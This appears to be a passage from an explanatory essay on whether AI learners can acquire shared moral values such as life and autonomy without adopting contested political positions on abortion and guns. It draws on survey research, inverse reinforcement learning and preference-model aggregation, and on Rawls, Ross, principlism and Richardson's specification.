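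In 2021, soon after Poland's near-total abortion ban, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues surveyed 479 Polish women, 332 of whom called themselves pro-choice and 147 pro-life. On the usual questionnaire, the pro-life women scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity, but these differences vanished once the researchers controlled for religious practice and political views. As a less direct measure, the researchers also had the women judge short scenarios, such as a man forbidding his wife to wear clothes he hasn't approved. With the same controls, pro-choice women still reacted more strongly to violations of care, fairness and liberty, and pro-life women to violations of authority and purity. People's judgements of specific cases may therefore contain information about their positions that is missing from their stated principles.

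These women differed more on religion than on most of the other measures. The two groups' average scores for religious practice were 1.64 standard deviations apart, a very large difference, while their views on economic issues hardly differed. A learner trained on American politics, where opposition to abortion tends to accompany conservative economics, would have misjudged many of them. It would also have been wrong to infer support for the ban from the label "pro-life", because the pro-life women's average support for the court ruling that introduced it was 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly below the midpoint. The researchers recruited mainly young women through a university website and social media during mass protests, so the exact figures may not hold for Poland as a whole. PsyPost (2024) describes a study of 25 populations in which people's endorsement of moral values also varied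 across cultures, though everyone in the sample was educated enough to complete an online survey.

People's broad outlook may affect their factual beliefs about guns. Dan Kahan and Donald Braman (2003), in *More Statistics, Less Persuasion*, found that Americans with an egalitarian or communal outlook tended to support gun control, while those with a hierarchical or individualist outlook tended to oppose it. They argued that outlook determines which danger people notice, being shot or being left defenceless, and that statistics are therefore unlikely to end the dispute. If they are right, better research on gun laws would produce less agreement than might be expected in a dispute that is partly about facts. PsyPost also reports a study in which party loyalty influenced Americans' views on gun control more strongly than ideology did.

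### Ambivalence

The third of Americans who accept both of Pew's statements may be confused, or they may find both persuasive. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's value pluralism model predicts that people will find an issue difficult when it involves a conflict between two values that they rank highly and about equally. They then tend to qualify their reasoning more and to acknowledge that either choice sacrifices something they value. Someone who clearly ranks one value above the other can simply follow the higher one.

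The same is true of the inequality in the previous section. A person who gives life a weight of 3 and autonomy a weight of 1 can lower her estimate of a fetus's moral status quite a lot without changing her verdict on abortion, but if her weights are 2.1 and 2, a small change reverses it. So two people may give a pollster the same answer even though only one of them would keep it after hearing about a slightly different pregnancy.

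Michael Alvarez and John Brehm (1995), in *American Ambivalence Towards Abortion Policy*, built this idea into a statistical model. An ordinary model of survey answers assumes that everyone's answers are equally variable. They let the variability differ from person to person, so that the chance of supporting legal abortion in a given case is

P = Φ(m / σ).

Here m is how strongly the person's views favour legality on balance, σ is how variable her answers are, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. If m is 1 and σ is 1, she supports legality 84 percent of the time. If conflict between her values raises σ to 2, her support falls to 69 percent of the time, with m unchanged. Alvarez and Brehm found that conflict between values did make people's answers on abortion more variable.

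A conflicted person gives great weight to two competing considerations and does not always resolve the conflict in the same way. A learner that overlooked this could mistake her for someone with mild opinions and adopt a moderate position on her behalf. Many people may not have tried to resolve the conflict, since only 36 percent of Americans told Pew in 2022 that they had given abortion a lot of thought before the survey.

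### Whether politics shapes values

Most of this research treats people's values as the cause of their political positions, but positions could also shape values. Someone might join a party because of her family, her friends or its economic policies, and later come to emphasize the values that support its other positions.

Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, used repeated surveys of the same people to test whether values or politics come first. They examined whether people's moral foundations helped to predict their later politics, or the reverse. According to Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals*, the data came from more than a thousand participants in the American National Election Studies, more than 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans from an online marketplace for paid tasks. Politics was two or three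 times better at predicting foundations, while foundations did not predict politics. Political attitudes were also more stable than moral foundations.

This is stronger evidence than a single survey could provide, but it is not conclusive. Hatemi cautions that prediction does not prove causation, and religion or upbringing could shape both politics and morals. Also, if the questionnaire measures foundations badly, they will look unstable and predict little, even if they are the real cause of people's politics. This is a realistic worry because in the Polish study, the questions within the care and fairness sets were only moderately consistent with one another, with reliability scores of 0.61 and 0.56 out of 1. Hatemi and colleagues looked for this problem in their own data and found no sign that it explained the result. They still describe their finding that politics is the better predictor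 as "some evidence", which seems about right.

Other panel research supports this. In *Party Identification and Core Political Values* (2005), the political scientist Paul Goren followed Americans through the 1990s and found that party identification shaped their later support for principles such as equal opportunity and limited government, but those principles did not shape party identification. However, these are explicitly political principles that politicians constantly argue about, so party may have less influence on whether someone thinks human life matters.

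Party differences in more personal concerns can reverse. In 2015, Gallup found that 48 percent of Republicans and 32 percent of Democrats worried that they or a family member would become a victim of a mass shooting. By 2026, the figures were 21 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats. Gallup did not follow the same individuals, and some people will have changed parties. But the issue more likely came to mean something different to each party, since Republicans are unlikely to have come to care less about their families.

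The partisan divide over abortion has also grown. Hartig and colleagues report that in 2007, 39 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of Democrats wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases. In 2026 the figures were 36 and 84 percent, so the gap doubled, almost entirely because of change among Democrats. Some Democrats may have changed their minds, and some opponents of abortion may have left the party. In either case, a learner trained on the later data would find a much tighter connection between party and position on abortion, even if no one valued life or autonomy any differently.

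A developer's ability to separate values from political positions depends partly on how much of the link between them comes from partisanship. If a position followed from the values themselves, a learner could hardly acquire one without the other. A link created by partisanship is easier to break in principle, because the same values existed without it, but it is also harder to detect. People reveal their party through their vocabulary, the news they share and the subjects they bring up, so a learner could connect these signals with a position on abortion even if the developer had removed every argument about abortion from the text in which people express their values.

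Political signals may be weaker in records of private life. Janoff-Bulman and Carnes (2016), in *Social Justice and Social Order*, found that liberals and conservatives differed over collective morality, which concerns how a society should regulate its members, but not in the principles they endorsed for governing themselves or treating other individuals. If people also act on these principles, a learner could find out a good deal about shared values from how people treat their relatives and neighbours, and pick up less of their politics than it would from how they argue about laws.

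## What observed behaviour reveals about values and their weights

A developer who doesn't want a machine to learn values from political argument could have it learn them from what people do instead. How much it could learn that way depends on how reward inference works and on which choices it observes.

### From choices to rewards

Reward inference starts from a record of the situations a person faced, the actions open to her in each, and the action she took. The developer decides which features of an outcome might matter and assumes that the person tends to choose whatever scores highest on some unknown reward function R. Since people are not perfectly consistent, a common version of the assumption allows for noise:

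P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(b)).

Here P(a) is the chance that she takes action a, and the sum runs over every action b that she could have taken. β measures how reliably she follows her own rewards. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If she has two actions to choose from and one has a reward 1 unit higher, she takes that one 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and 95 percent of the time when β is 3.

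Many choices unfold over a long series of steps, like a drive across a city. For these, a widely used method called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning works by repeated correction:

1. The program starts with a guess at the reward function.
2. It works out how someone with those rewards would behave.
3. It compares how often this simulated person would end up in each situation with how often the real person did.
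4. It raises the reward for situations that the real person reached more often than the simulated one, lowers it for the others, and goes back to the second step.

If the first guess were that the driver who slows down outside a school cares only about arriving on time, the simulated driver would speed past the school. The program would then raise the reward for driving slowly there, and would stop adjusting it once the simulated driver behaved like the real one.

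Many reward functions can produce the same behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who always picks option a when b and c are also available. Every reward function that ranks a first fits her choices, so they don't show whether she prefers b to c. That may not matter until a becomes unavailable. In most wanted pregnancies, doctors can protect both the woman and the fetus, and everyone involved wants them to. A learner could watch thousands of these cases and still not know what people would choose when doctors can't protect both.

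### Learning what a value means before learning its weight

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues distinguish value groundings from value systems. A value grounding measures how well each option serves each value, before anyone weighs the values against one another. A value system is an agent's ranking of the options, built on that grounding. In the formula R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, the φs come from the grounding and the ws come from the value system.

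The paper's running example is a driver choosing between two routes. The short route through the city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, because it is quick but wastes fuel in traffic. The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who counts efficiency twice as much as sustainability gives the first route a total of −5.6 and the second −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though the city centre route scores better on efficiency, the value that matters more to her. A weight means little by itself, because the same driver would need a different weight to make the same choice if fuel were measured in different units.

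The first stage of their method learns the grounding, one value at a time, from comparisons that experts supply. It is not enough for an expert to say which of two routes is more sustainable, because the weights will later trade a little of one value for a lot of another, and for that the program needs to know how large the differences are. Each comparison therefore comes with a number

y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′)),

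where τ and τ′ are the two courses of action and A is how well each serves the value. If they serve it equally well, y is 0.5. A neural network then learns scores that reproduce these numbers. Where experts can't be so precise, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each course on a scale and calculating y from the ratings.

The second stage applies maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to an agent's observed behaviour. The grounding stays fixed, so only the weights are left to learn.

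They tested both stages on simulated agents in two environments. In the first, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible whatever the danger). In the second, drivers on a 714-segment map of part of Shanghai's road network weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned a grounding for the firefighters from 10,000 comparisons for each value, and this grounding ranked pairs of courses of action correctly between 98.7 and 99.5 percent of the time, depending on the weights. On the road network, it reached 100 percent with 7,000 comparisons. When the program also learned the weights, it predicted the firefighters' preferences with over 99 percent accuracy and the drivers' with between 95 and 99.8 percent.

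These results are excellent, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated agents added up weighted values, as the method assumes, and the program learned their weights from the exact probabilities of their actions rather than from a limited sample of what they did. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far the results will carry over to real data.

Even under these conditions, the program sometimes found the wrong weights. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, a third to comfort and two thirds to efficiency. The program estimated 0.148 for sustainability, 0.405 for comfort and 0.447 for efficiency. These weights reproduced the driver's routes perfectly but got 5 percent of her preferences between randomly chosen routes wrong. Fast roads on this map also save fuel, so drivers who care about time often take the same road as drivers who care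 about the environment. Life and bodily autonomy are correlated in the same way in most medical care. A patient who agrees to a life-saving operation serves both values, so her consent reveals almost nothing about how she would trade one for the other.

The method also assumes that everyone has roughly the same grounding and differs only in their weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues admit that this is not always true, since one person may understand fairness as balanced give and take and another as an equal division of work. They think the assumption is reasonable in some fields, such as medicine, where people largely agree on what autonomy and beneficence mean. But Thomson, Marquis and Dworkin disagreed about scope and specification, which are both part of the grounding.

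### A worked example with two values

An example shows what happens when the grounding is in dispute. Suppose autonomy has weight w and life has weight 1 − w. Each option scores points on both values, and the alternative scores zero.

| Choice | Autonomy | Life | People choose it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect an adult's refusal of a minor operation | +1 | −0.1 | w > 0.091 |
| Require seat belts for children | −0.1 | +1 | w < 0.909 |
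| Permit an abortion | +1 | −s | w > s/(1 + s) |

The first two choices are uncontested. Respecting the refusal is better than overriding it if w − 0.1(1 − w) is above zero, which means w is above 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. Similarly, requiring seat belts implies that w is below 1/1.1, or about 0.909. A learner that observes both choices can rule out that people care about only one of the values, but w could still be anywhere between those limits.

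In the third row, s is again the scope judgement, but it can exceed 1 because this example uses a scale on which the life score for seat belts is 1. Permitting the abortion is better than forbidding it if w exceeds s/(1 + s). This threshold is 0.091 when s is 0.1 and 0.909 when s is 10. For any s between 0.1 and 10, the threshold falls within the range of w that the uncontested choices leave open, so those choices don't determine whether to permit abortion. They would determine it only for a learner that already had an extreme view of the fetus, which would have to permit abortion if s were below 0.1 and forbid it if s were above 10.

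Agreed cases in which more is at stake on both sides can narrow the range of weights, but only as far as people also agree that those cases are like the contested one. Many people accept, for instance, that a competent adult may refuse even an operation that would save her life. If that scores +1 on autonomy and −1 on life, w must be above 0.5, and permitting abortion follows whenever s is below 1. But the adult is risking her own life. Opponents of abortion will say that respect for life requires more when the life belongs to someone else, and a learner that applies the weight from the first case to abortion has implicitly rejected their specification.

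Contested choices are more informative, but they reveal weight and scope only in combination. A woman who would permit abortion up to 12 weeks of pregnancy and forbid it afterwards is exactly balanced at 12 weeks, so s must equal w/(1 − w). That is true if w is 0.5 and s is 1, if w is 0.75 and s is 3, or if w is 0.25 and s is one third. Adding the uncontested choices helps only slightly, because w can still be anything from 0.091 to 0.909, and the moral status she gives the fetus at 12 weeks can therefore vary a hundredfold. A learner could predict her opinion on every abortion case it was likely to meet and still be unable to tell whether she values autonomy highly or thinks a fetus has little moral status.

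This is partly good news for a developer who wants shared values without positions. At least in this example, data from only uncontested choices contain the values without the position. That leaves the separate problem of what the learner should do with a weight that could be anything between 0.091 and 0.909. Most learning programs report a single number instead of a range, and that number comes from the starting guess or from a built-in preference for simple or moderate answers. If the program stops at 0.5 and scores the fetus at 0.8, it will permit abortion, even though it didn't learn that view from anyone it observed.

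### Learning from people who disagree

So far the example has involved one person, or people who all choose alike. When a developer fits a single weight to choices pooled from many people, disagreement between them looks like noise.

Suppose that s is 1, so that permitting abortion is better than forbidding it by 2w − 1, and that 60 percent of the recorded choices are to permit. Under the noisy choice rule, the fitted weight has to satisfy

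β(2w − 1) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

The same 60 percent gives a weight on autonomy of 0.91 if the developer assumes that people are erratic and sets β at 0.5, 0.70 if β is 1, and 0.52 if β is 10. The uncontested choices can help set β, because nearly everyone makes them the same way, which suggests that people are not very erratic. With β at 10 and w at 0.52, the model predicts about 99 percent agreement on both the minor operation and the seat belts, which seems realistic. However, it then treats everybody as almost exactly undecided about abortion, with 60 percent happening to come down on one side. Some people are like that, as Alvarez and Brehm found. But the same figures would result if 60 percent of people were firmly on one side and 40 percent firmly on the other. The pooled record cannot distinguish these two cases, though records that link several choices to the same person could.

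The problem gets worse when a program acts on the reward function it has learned, because it normally chooses whatever scores highest. With w at 0.52, permitting scores 0.04 more than forbidding, so the program permits every time, although only 60 percent of people in the data did. It would do the same if w were 0.91 or if only 51 percent of people had chosen to permit. A program that chose at random in proportion to the data would preserve the 60/40 split, but few people would want a doctor or a judge to decide that way.

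The majority's preferred answer doesn't always win, either, because the result can depend on which chatbot answers the developer asks people to compare. Suppose that 60 percent of raters prefer an answer saying that abortion should be legal, and 40 percent prefer one saying that it should be illegal. The developer then adds a clumsier version of the "illegal" answer, which everyone considers worse than the original. The majority ranks the "legal" answer first, the original "illegal" answer second and the clumsy version last. The minority ranks the original "illegal" answer first, the clumsy version second and the "legal" answer last. If raters see each pair equally often, the "legal" answer wins 60 percent of its comparisons. The original "illegal" answer wins 40 percent of its comparisons with the "legal" one and all of its comparisons with the clumsy version, for an average of 70 percent.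 A standard reward model that fits one score to each answer will therefore score the original "illegal" answer highest. It will predict that about 58 percent of people prefer that answer to the "legal" one, when only 40 percent do.

Ranking options by the share of comparisons they win amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, whose winner can change when candidates are added or removed. If raters judge essays on abortion by which side they take, a developer who meant to collect opinions about the quality of writing has in effect held a vote on abortion, under a rule she did not choose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the underlying problem hidden context: something that affects people's judgements, such as which side a rater is on, but is missing from the learner's data. One response, as the title suggests, is to learn a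 distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. An answer that 60 percent of raters love and 40 percent hate would then look different from one that everybody finds acceptable. This would show the developer where the model is about to adopt a position, though not which answer it should give.

Another response, in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), is to stop pooling and instead learn one grounding for the whole society and a separate set of weights for each group of like-minded people. The program shows every agent pairs of possible courses of action and asks which one better serves each value and which one the agent prefers overall. It then assigns each agent to the group whose weights best predict its preferences, adjusts the grounding and the weights,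 and repeats. As it learns, it also asks about the situations that its own learned behaviour leads to.

They again used simulated agents. One society had 15 firefighters with five different value systems. The other had 28 car drivers with 14 value systems, who weighed reaching their destination against safety and comfort. The program sorted the firefighters into four or five groups and correctly predicted 96.8 percent of an average agent's preferences. It sorted the drivers into four to six groups and predicted 90.8 percent. It was less successful at learning what the drivers' values meant. Its answers matched theirs on 88.6 percent of questions about reaching the destination but only 74.8 percent of questions about comfort. In some runs, it also found two groups whose different weights led to identical behaviour, so no one could have told their members apart by watching them.

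Separate groups are clearly better than a single average that fits nobody. For abortion, though, the shared grounding could make the program's estimates wrong for both sides. Suppose everyone gives life and autonomy equal weight, but one camp sets s at 0.5 and the other at 2. A program that assumes a common s of 1 and infers weights from how strongly each camp holds its view will estimate autonomy's weight at 0.625 for the first camp and 0.25 for the second. Both estimates are within the limits set by the uncontested choices, so those choices would not expose the mistake. The program would falsely report that the second camp cares much less about women's autonomy than the first.

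Questions about individual values might expose disagreement over what a value covers. If the program asks which of two outcomes better serves human life, opposing sides of the abortion debate will answer differently whenever a fetus is involved. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure how well the learned grounding agrees with each person's own, and a low score on one value could warn a developer of such a disagreement. They haven't tested this, because every agent in their simulations started with the same grounding. It would also require asking people questions instead of only watching them.

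### Altruism in an online kitchen

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington tried reward inference on real people. They recruited 300 American adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Each player controlled a chef and had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible. In a neighbouring kitchen, a second chef, secretly run by a computer, had to walk much further to fetch onions and called for help. The player could leave an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this left less time for their own soups.

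In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues took 2,958 short sequences of play from that round, each beginning when a player picked up an onion and ending when she put it in her pot or on the bridge, and used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer a separate reward function for each group. In both functions, the reward for having onions in one's own pot, which is the point of the game, was high. With that reward set at 1, the reward for the other chef having an onion was 0.27 in the Latino players' function and 0.08 in the White players' function.

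Oliveira and colleagues then applied these numbers to a different task, in which a program received an irregular salary and could donate money to a poorer neighbour. The program with the Latino players' rewards donated more often. Copying the players' movements could not have produced this result, since the donation task has no onions or bridges. However, the researchers decided by hand to treat an onion in the other kitchen as money in the neighbour's account. They also didn't test people on the donation task, so nobody knows whether the two groups would have behaved as the programs did.

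Both of the study's reward functions give helping some value, and the program learned this from behaviour alone, without any statement about politics or morality. This is encouraging for the question of shared values and fits the account of a shared value with different weights. But the weights describe group averages, which predict little about individuals. In an earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 percent of the variation in how much people shared. Men shared more than women, and this difference was about twice as large as the one between the ethnic groups. Women made up 78 percent of the White players but only 52 percent of the Latino players, so a program trained on each group's average also learned some of the gender difference. The ethnic difference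 remained significant after the researchers controlled for gender, but the reward functions do not separate the two.

The later rounds show how quickly behaviour can change. In the second round, players moved to the less convenient kitchen, where the computer-controlled chef either helped them or ignored them, at random. Back in the first kitchen for the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as much as before, while the others hardly changed. It is more plausible that the helped players had learned what it was like to need help, or felt that they ought to return a favour, than that a minute of play had doubled their concern for others. Oliveira and colleagues trained their programs only on the first round. If they had used the third, they would probably have inferred considerably more altruistic values from the same people.

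Political differences also appeared in the third round, where left-leaning players shared more than centrists, but only among players who had received help. The researchers caution that they would have needed many more participants to confirm this. If the pattern is real, a developer could not assume that a value learned from a cooking game is free of politics, even though the link is far weaker than in arguments about abortion. The players' pay also did not depend on how many soups they delivered, so those who shared gave up only points.

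### Law, cost and circumstance

Every method so far has assumed that people choose what they value, apart from some random error. Without an assumption of that kind, we cannot infer anything about preferences from behaviour. A chess player who loses every game may want to win and play badly, want to lose and play brilliantly, or want nothing and move the pieces out of habit. Each explanation pairs a set of preferences with a theory of how she turns preferences into moves, and all three fit every game she has played.

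In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) showed that this problem is general and that more data will not solve it. They argued that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, also fails, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. A chess player who perfectly pursues defeat is no more complicated to describe than one who perfectly pursues victory. To choose between explanations, a learner needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from watching them. Humans constantly make such assumptions, for example when they take a groan after a lost queen as a sign of regret. A developer can build some of these assumptions into a program, but on a contested question they may be contested too. Someone who thinks that women often have abortions under pressure will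 read the same medical records differently from someone who thinks that they usually choose freely.

Abortion surveys show why it is difficult to infer values from choices. In a 2014 national survey of American abortion patients, the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, found that roughly a quarter were Catholic and about one in eight were evangelical Protestants. Both traditions are known for opposing abortion. A program that treats each choice as an expression of values would infer that these women rank their autonomy above the life of a fetus. Some probably do. Others may believe they did something wrong, or may attach great weight to fetal life but face a pregnancy that threatens everything else they care about. In an earlier Guttmacher survey, about three quarters of patients said they could not afford a baby. With more money, many might have chosen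 differently without any change in their values.

Laws also affect the records. If a state bans abortion, its clinics will soon report almost none, and a program without information about the ban might infer that the state's residents had suddenly come to value fetal life more. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method for individual agents can account for this, because its model of the environment can include the penalties for breaking a rule. A program with that information could infer that people were avoiding punishment, but it would learn very little about the values of anyone the penalty deterred. The method also assumes that agents consider other needs and goals only to break ties between options that serve their values equally well. This assumption doesn't fit a patient who is worried about rent, unless the developer adds rent to the list of values.

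Gun ownership is no easier to interpret. When Pew Research Center asked American gun owners in 2023 why they had a gun, 72 percent named protection as a major reason, about a third named hunting, and 30 percent named sport shooting. A program that counted every purchase as evidence of the value of self-defence would be wrong about many of the hunters. It could also be wrong about the people who bought a gun for protection. Suppose that someone buys one if

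w × p × h > c,

where w is the weight she gives to self-defence, p is how likely she thinks an attack is, h is how much she thinks a gun would help, and c covers the price, the paperwork and the risk of an accident at home. Her purchase reveals only that the left side is larger. A woman who lives on a dangerous street may buy a gun while giving self-defence half the weight that her sister does, and the sister, who lives somewhere quiet, may never think of owning one.

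## Whether values without trade-off weights can guide action

A learner that observes only uncontested choices learns that life and autonomy both matter but learns very little about how to trade one for the other. Moral philosophers have long asked whether such knowledge is useful, because most people also hold several values without a formula for combining them.

Two cases help to compare the answers. In one, a patient with appendicitis understands the operation and asks for it, so protecting her life and respecting her control over her body are both reasons to operate. In the other, a woman wants to end a pregnancy, and the values of life and control over one's body conflict as they are usually understood.

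### Principles without priorities

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) used the word "intuitionism" for the view that there are several basic principles and no rule for deciding between them when they conflict, so people have to ask which balance seems right. He thought most everyday morality works like this. Someone setting a fair wage considers skill, training, effort, responsibility, danger and need, and nobody would go by any one of these alone. But people with more education tend to stress skill, while people with less tend to stress need.

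More general principles have the same problem. Rawls considered a theory with only two principles, which were to produce as much satisfaction as possible and to distribute it equally. A society with more total satisfaction and more equality than another is better whatever the weights, but if it has more of one and less of the other, the ranking depends on how much satisfaction would make up for a given loss of equality. Two people can accept both principles and still rank the same two societies differently because they disagree about that trade-off. Rawls added that such differences often match "profoundly opposed political convictions".

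Operating on the appendicitis patient is like choosing the society with more of both values, because it doesn't require trading one value off against another. Abortion is like the other comparison, which does require a trade-off, at least for anyone who thinks the value of human life covers the fetus.

Rawls concluded that weights are an essential part of a conception of justice and that intuitionism is only "half a conception". If people weigh principles differently and cannot give reasons for their weights, they have nothing left to discuss. But he did not think intuitionism irrational, and he allowed that it might be true. He also thought that a list of principles is useful without weights because it identifies the considerations that matter. If people happen to weigh them alike, it makes no practical difference that nobody can state the rule they are following. By that standard, life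 and autonomy are adequate guides for most of medicine, where people weigh them alike, but not for abortion, where they don't.

Rawls's own remedy was to ask which principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society, and to rank some of those principles absolutely ahead of others. He put equal liberty ahead of the principle governing economic inequality. An absolute ranking removes the need for weighing, but Rawls warned that it only works when people can fully satisfy the higher principles, since otherwise the lower ones never apply. It would suit life and autonomy badly, because few people on either side of the abortion debate would accept the consequences of ranking one absolutely ahead of the other. If life always came first, the state could seize a kidney from anyone who had two. If autonomy always came first, a fetus would have no protection even in the last week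 of pregnancy.

When Rawls later mentioned abortion in a footnote to *Political Liberalism* (1993), he did what he had criticised intuitionists for doing. He listed three values (respect for human life, the continuation of society over time and the equality of women) and wrote that any reasonable balance of them would allow abortion in the first three months. He afterwards explained that this was his opinion, and not meant as an argument.

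### Judgement in the particular case

Decades earlier, the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross had defended a theory of the kind that Rawls found incomplete. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he argued that people have several distinct duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favours, helping others and not injuring them. He called these prima facie duties because each one determines what a person should do only if no other duty outweighs it. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial reason should break the promise if doing so would prevent a serious accident. Ross thought that when duties conflict, a person should study the situation until she forms a considered opinion about which is more pressing, but he insisted that this is never more than an opinion.

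He expected the complaint that this leaves people without a principle for deciding. He replied that the main rival theory, under which people should produce as much good as possible, has the same problem. Its supporters recognised several kinds of good, and they too had only an opinion about whether, say, some knowledge was a greater good than some pleasure. This is a fair point against them, but it doesn't supply the missing principle.

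Ross's better argument was that a single principle misdescribes what people believe. Suppose that keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good for the recipient, while breaking it would do 1,001 units of good for somebody else. Hardly anyone would think the extra unit justifies breaking the promise, although a much larger gain might. But this example still gives the promise a weight, since it counts for more than one unit of good and less than some larger amount. Ross therefore relied on weights but denied that there is any general rule for finding them. He offered only a rough ordering, in which the duty not to injure people is more binding than the duty to help them.

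*What Makes Right Acts Right?* (Ross, 1930), the chapter that sets out the theory, distinguishes between confidence in the principles and confidence in a verdict. Ross thought the principles were as certain as the axioms of arithmetic. He compared a verdict on a particular act to the judgement that a poem is beautiful on the whole, which nobody can deduce from a list of its good and bad lines. A person can therefore be sure that life and autonomy matter and still treat any verdict on abortion as a moral risk. In a footnote, Ross separated his essential moral convictions from others he regarded as fallible opinions about how well certain institutions and kinds of action turn out. He seemed to have little difficulty drawing this distinction, which is close to the one between shared values and contested positions.

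The appendicitis patient is an easy case for his theory. He thought that almost every act has something against it, and operating does too, because the surgeon has to cut her open. But everyone who considers the case reaches the same opinion.

The rough ordering is of limited help with abortion. If injuring is worse than failing to help, the ordering seems to favour the fetus, but Thomson's violinist thought experiment raises the question of whether a woman who ends a pregnancy injures the fetus or stops helping it, and the ordering applies only once that question is answered. It is also unclear whose considered opinion should count. Ross relied on the convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people, whom he regarded as heirs to many generations of moral reflection, and such people disagree about abortion.

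Rawls explained how an intuitionist can rely on judgement even if her judgements imply weights. She can agree that anyone's consistent judgements would fit some set of weights, and that an observer who knew the weights could predict the judgements. She denies only that a moral principle explains why those weights are the right ones. That difference may matter to philosophers, but it is not much help to someone trying to keep values apart from positions. If a person's judgements about abortion predictably favour one side, she has a position, even if she never thought about weights.

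### Four principles in medicine

The argument became practical in medical ethics. In 1979, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which sets out four principles for doctors to consider: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. None automatically takes priority.

K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert criticised this approach in 1990 and named it "principlism". They argued that the principles give a doctor a checklist of considerations worth thinking about, but no guidance on what to do about them. The four principles borrow from different moral theories, and nothing connects them or resolves their conflicts. Clouser and Gert also thought the list could mislead her into believing that she had decided a case by applying a principle when she had really decided it on other grounds, which she then never examined.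 A BMJ blog post makes the same complaint about the lack of a way to decide whether autonomy or beneficence wins. According to the post, Raanan Gillon, a well-known defender of the four principles, has an answer but probably reached it by fiat.

Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, replied that no field with conflicting principles can escape judgement, and gave law as another example. Principles still constrain the person judging, so her decision is not arbitrary as long as she stays within what they demand, even if she lets one principle override another. He and Childress also set conditions for overriding a principle. She needs good reasons for preferring the principle she follows, a realistic chance of achieving its aim, and no morally better alternative. She must also infringe the other principle as little as possible, limit the bad effects and treat everyone impartially.

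Calling these conditions a "checklist" understates how much they guide action. A doctor who wants to isolate a patient with a dangerous infection must choose the shortest period that will work, and must not isolate him at all if a mask would protect other people equally well. She can work this out without giving his freedom an exact weight. But one condition is having good reasons, and opponents in the abortion debate disagree about which reasons are good. Each side thinks it meets this condition, and both could meet the others while reaching opposite verdicts.

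Clouser and Gert, the best-known critics of the checklist, preferred a system that Gert had developed, with moral rules against killing, causing pain, deceiving and so on. To justify breaking a rule, a person must ask whether an impartial, rational person would be willing for everyone to know that they too may break it in the same circumstances. This is more systematic than four unranked principles, but Gert accepted that fully informed, impartial people may still disagree, because they rank harms differently or disagree about whom the rules protect. He thought that people disagree about abortion for the second reason, so he and Clouser did not claim to settle it either.

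Annoni (2026) argues that the two camps' approaches are incommensurable, since one derives norms for medicine from a systematic moral theory and the other starts from practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Beauchamp and Childress have generally tried to absorb their critics' points, while Gert preferred to distinguish his approach sharply from everyone else's. The methods do differ, but both justify the appendicitis operation and neither gives a single answer on abortion.

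### Specifying instead of weighing

In *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990), the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed that people resolve conflicts between norms by making the norms more specific, adding details about who, when, how and for what purpose until they no longer conflict. This method relies neither on ranking the norms nor on balancing them intuitively.

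"Keep patients' secrets" conflicts with "protect people from violence" when a patient threatens to kill his brother. A hospital could specify the first norm as "keep patients' secrets, except when disclosing one is necessary to prevent serious violence". Its doctors could then apply the new norm without balancing the two. On Richardson's view, a good specification makes all of a person's norms fit together better. The person can also state and defend it, which is harder to do with an opinion about which duty feels more pressing. *Specifying Specification* (Paulo, 2016) describes specification as a highly acclaimed way of keeping the foundations of an ethical theory firmly connected to its applications.

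Richardson has a reply to the objection that the hospital made an exception for violence because a life outweighs a secret, and so weighed the two values after all. The hospital could have argued from the purpose of confidentiality. Doctors keep secrets so that patients can safely seek help, and planning a murder is not part of that purpose. If this argument is sound, the hospital resolved the conflict by understanding confidentiality better, without needing to know how much it weighs. Other conflicts may be harder to resolve this way. If the patient threatened only to slash his brother's tyres, the purpose of confidentiality would be much the same, and the hospital would probably have to ask whether the damage was serious enough to justify breaking it.

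For the appendicitis patient, specification produces rules that nearly everyone accepts, such as "operate only with the patient's informed consent". For abortion, it produces rival rules, because "do not kill" could become "do not kill any human being, born or unborn" or "do not kill unjustly", with a clause that it is not unjust to stop supporting someone with one's own body. Either could fit well with the rest of a thoughtful person's norms, so Richardson's test does not decide between them.

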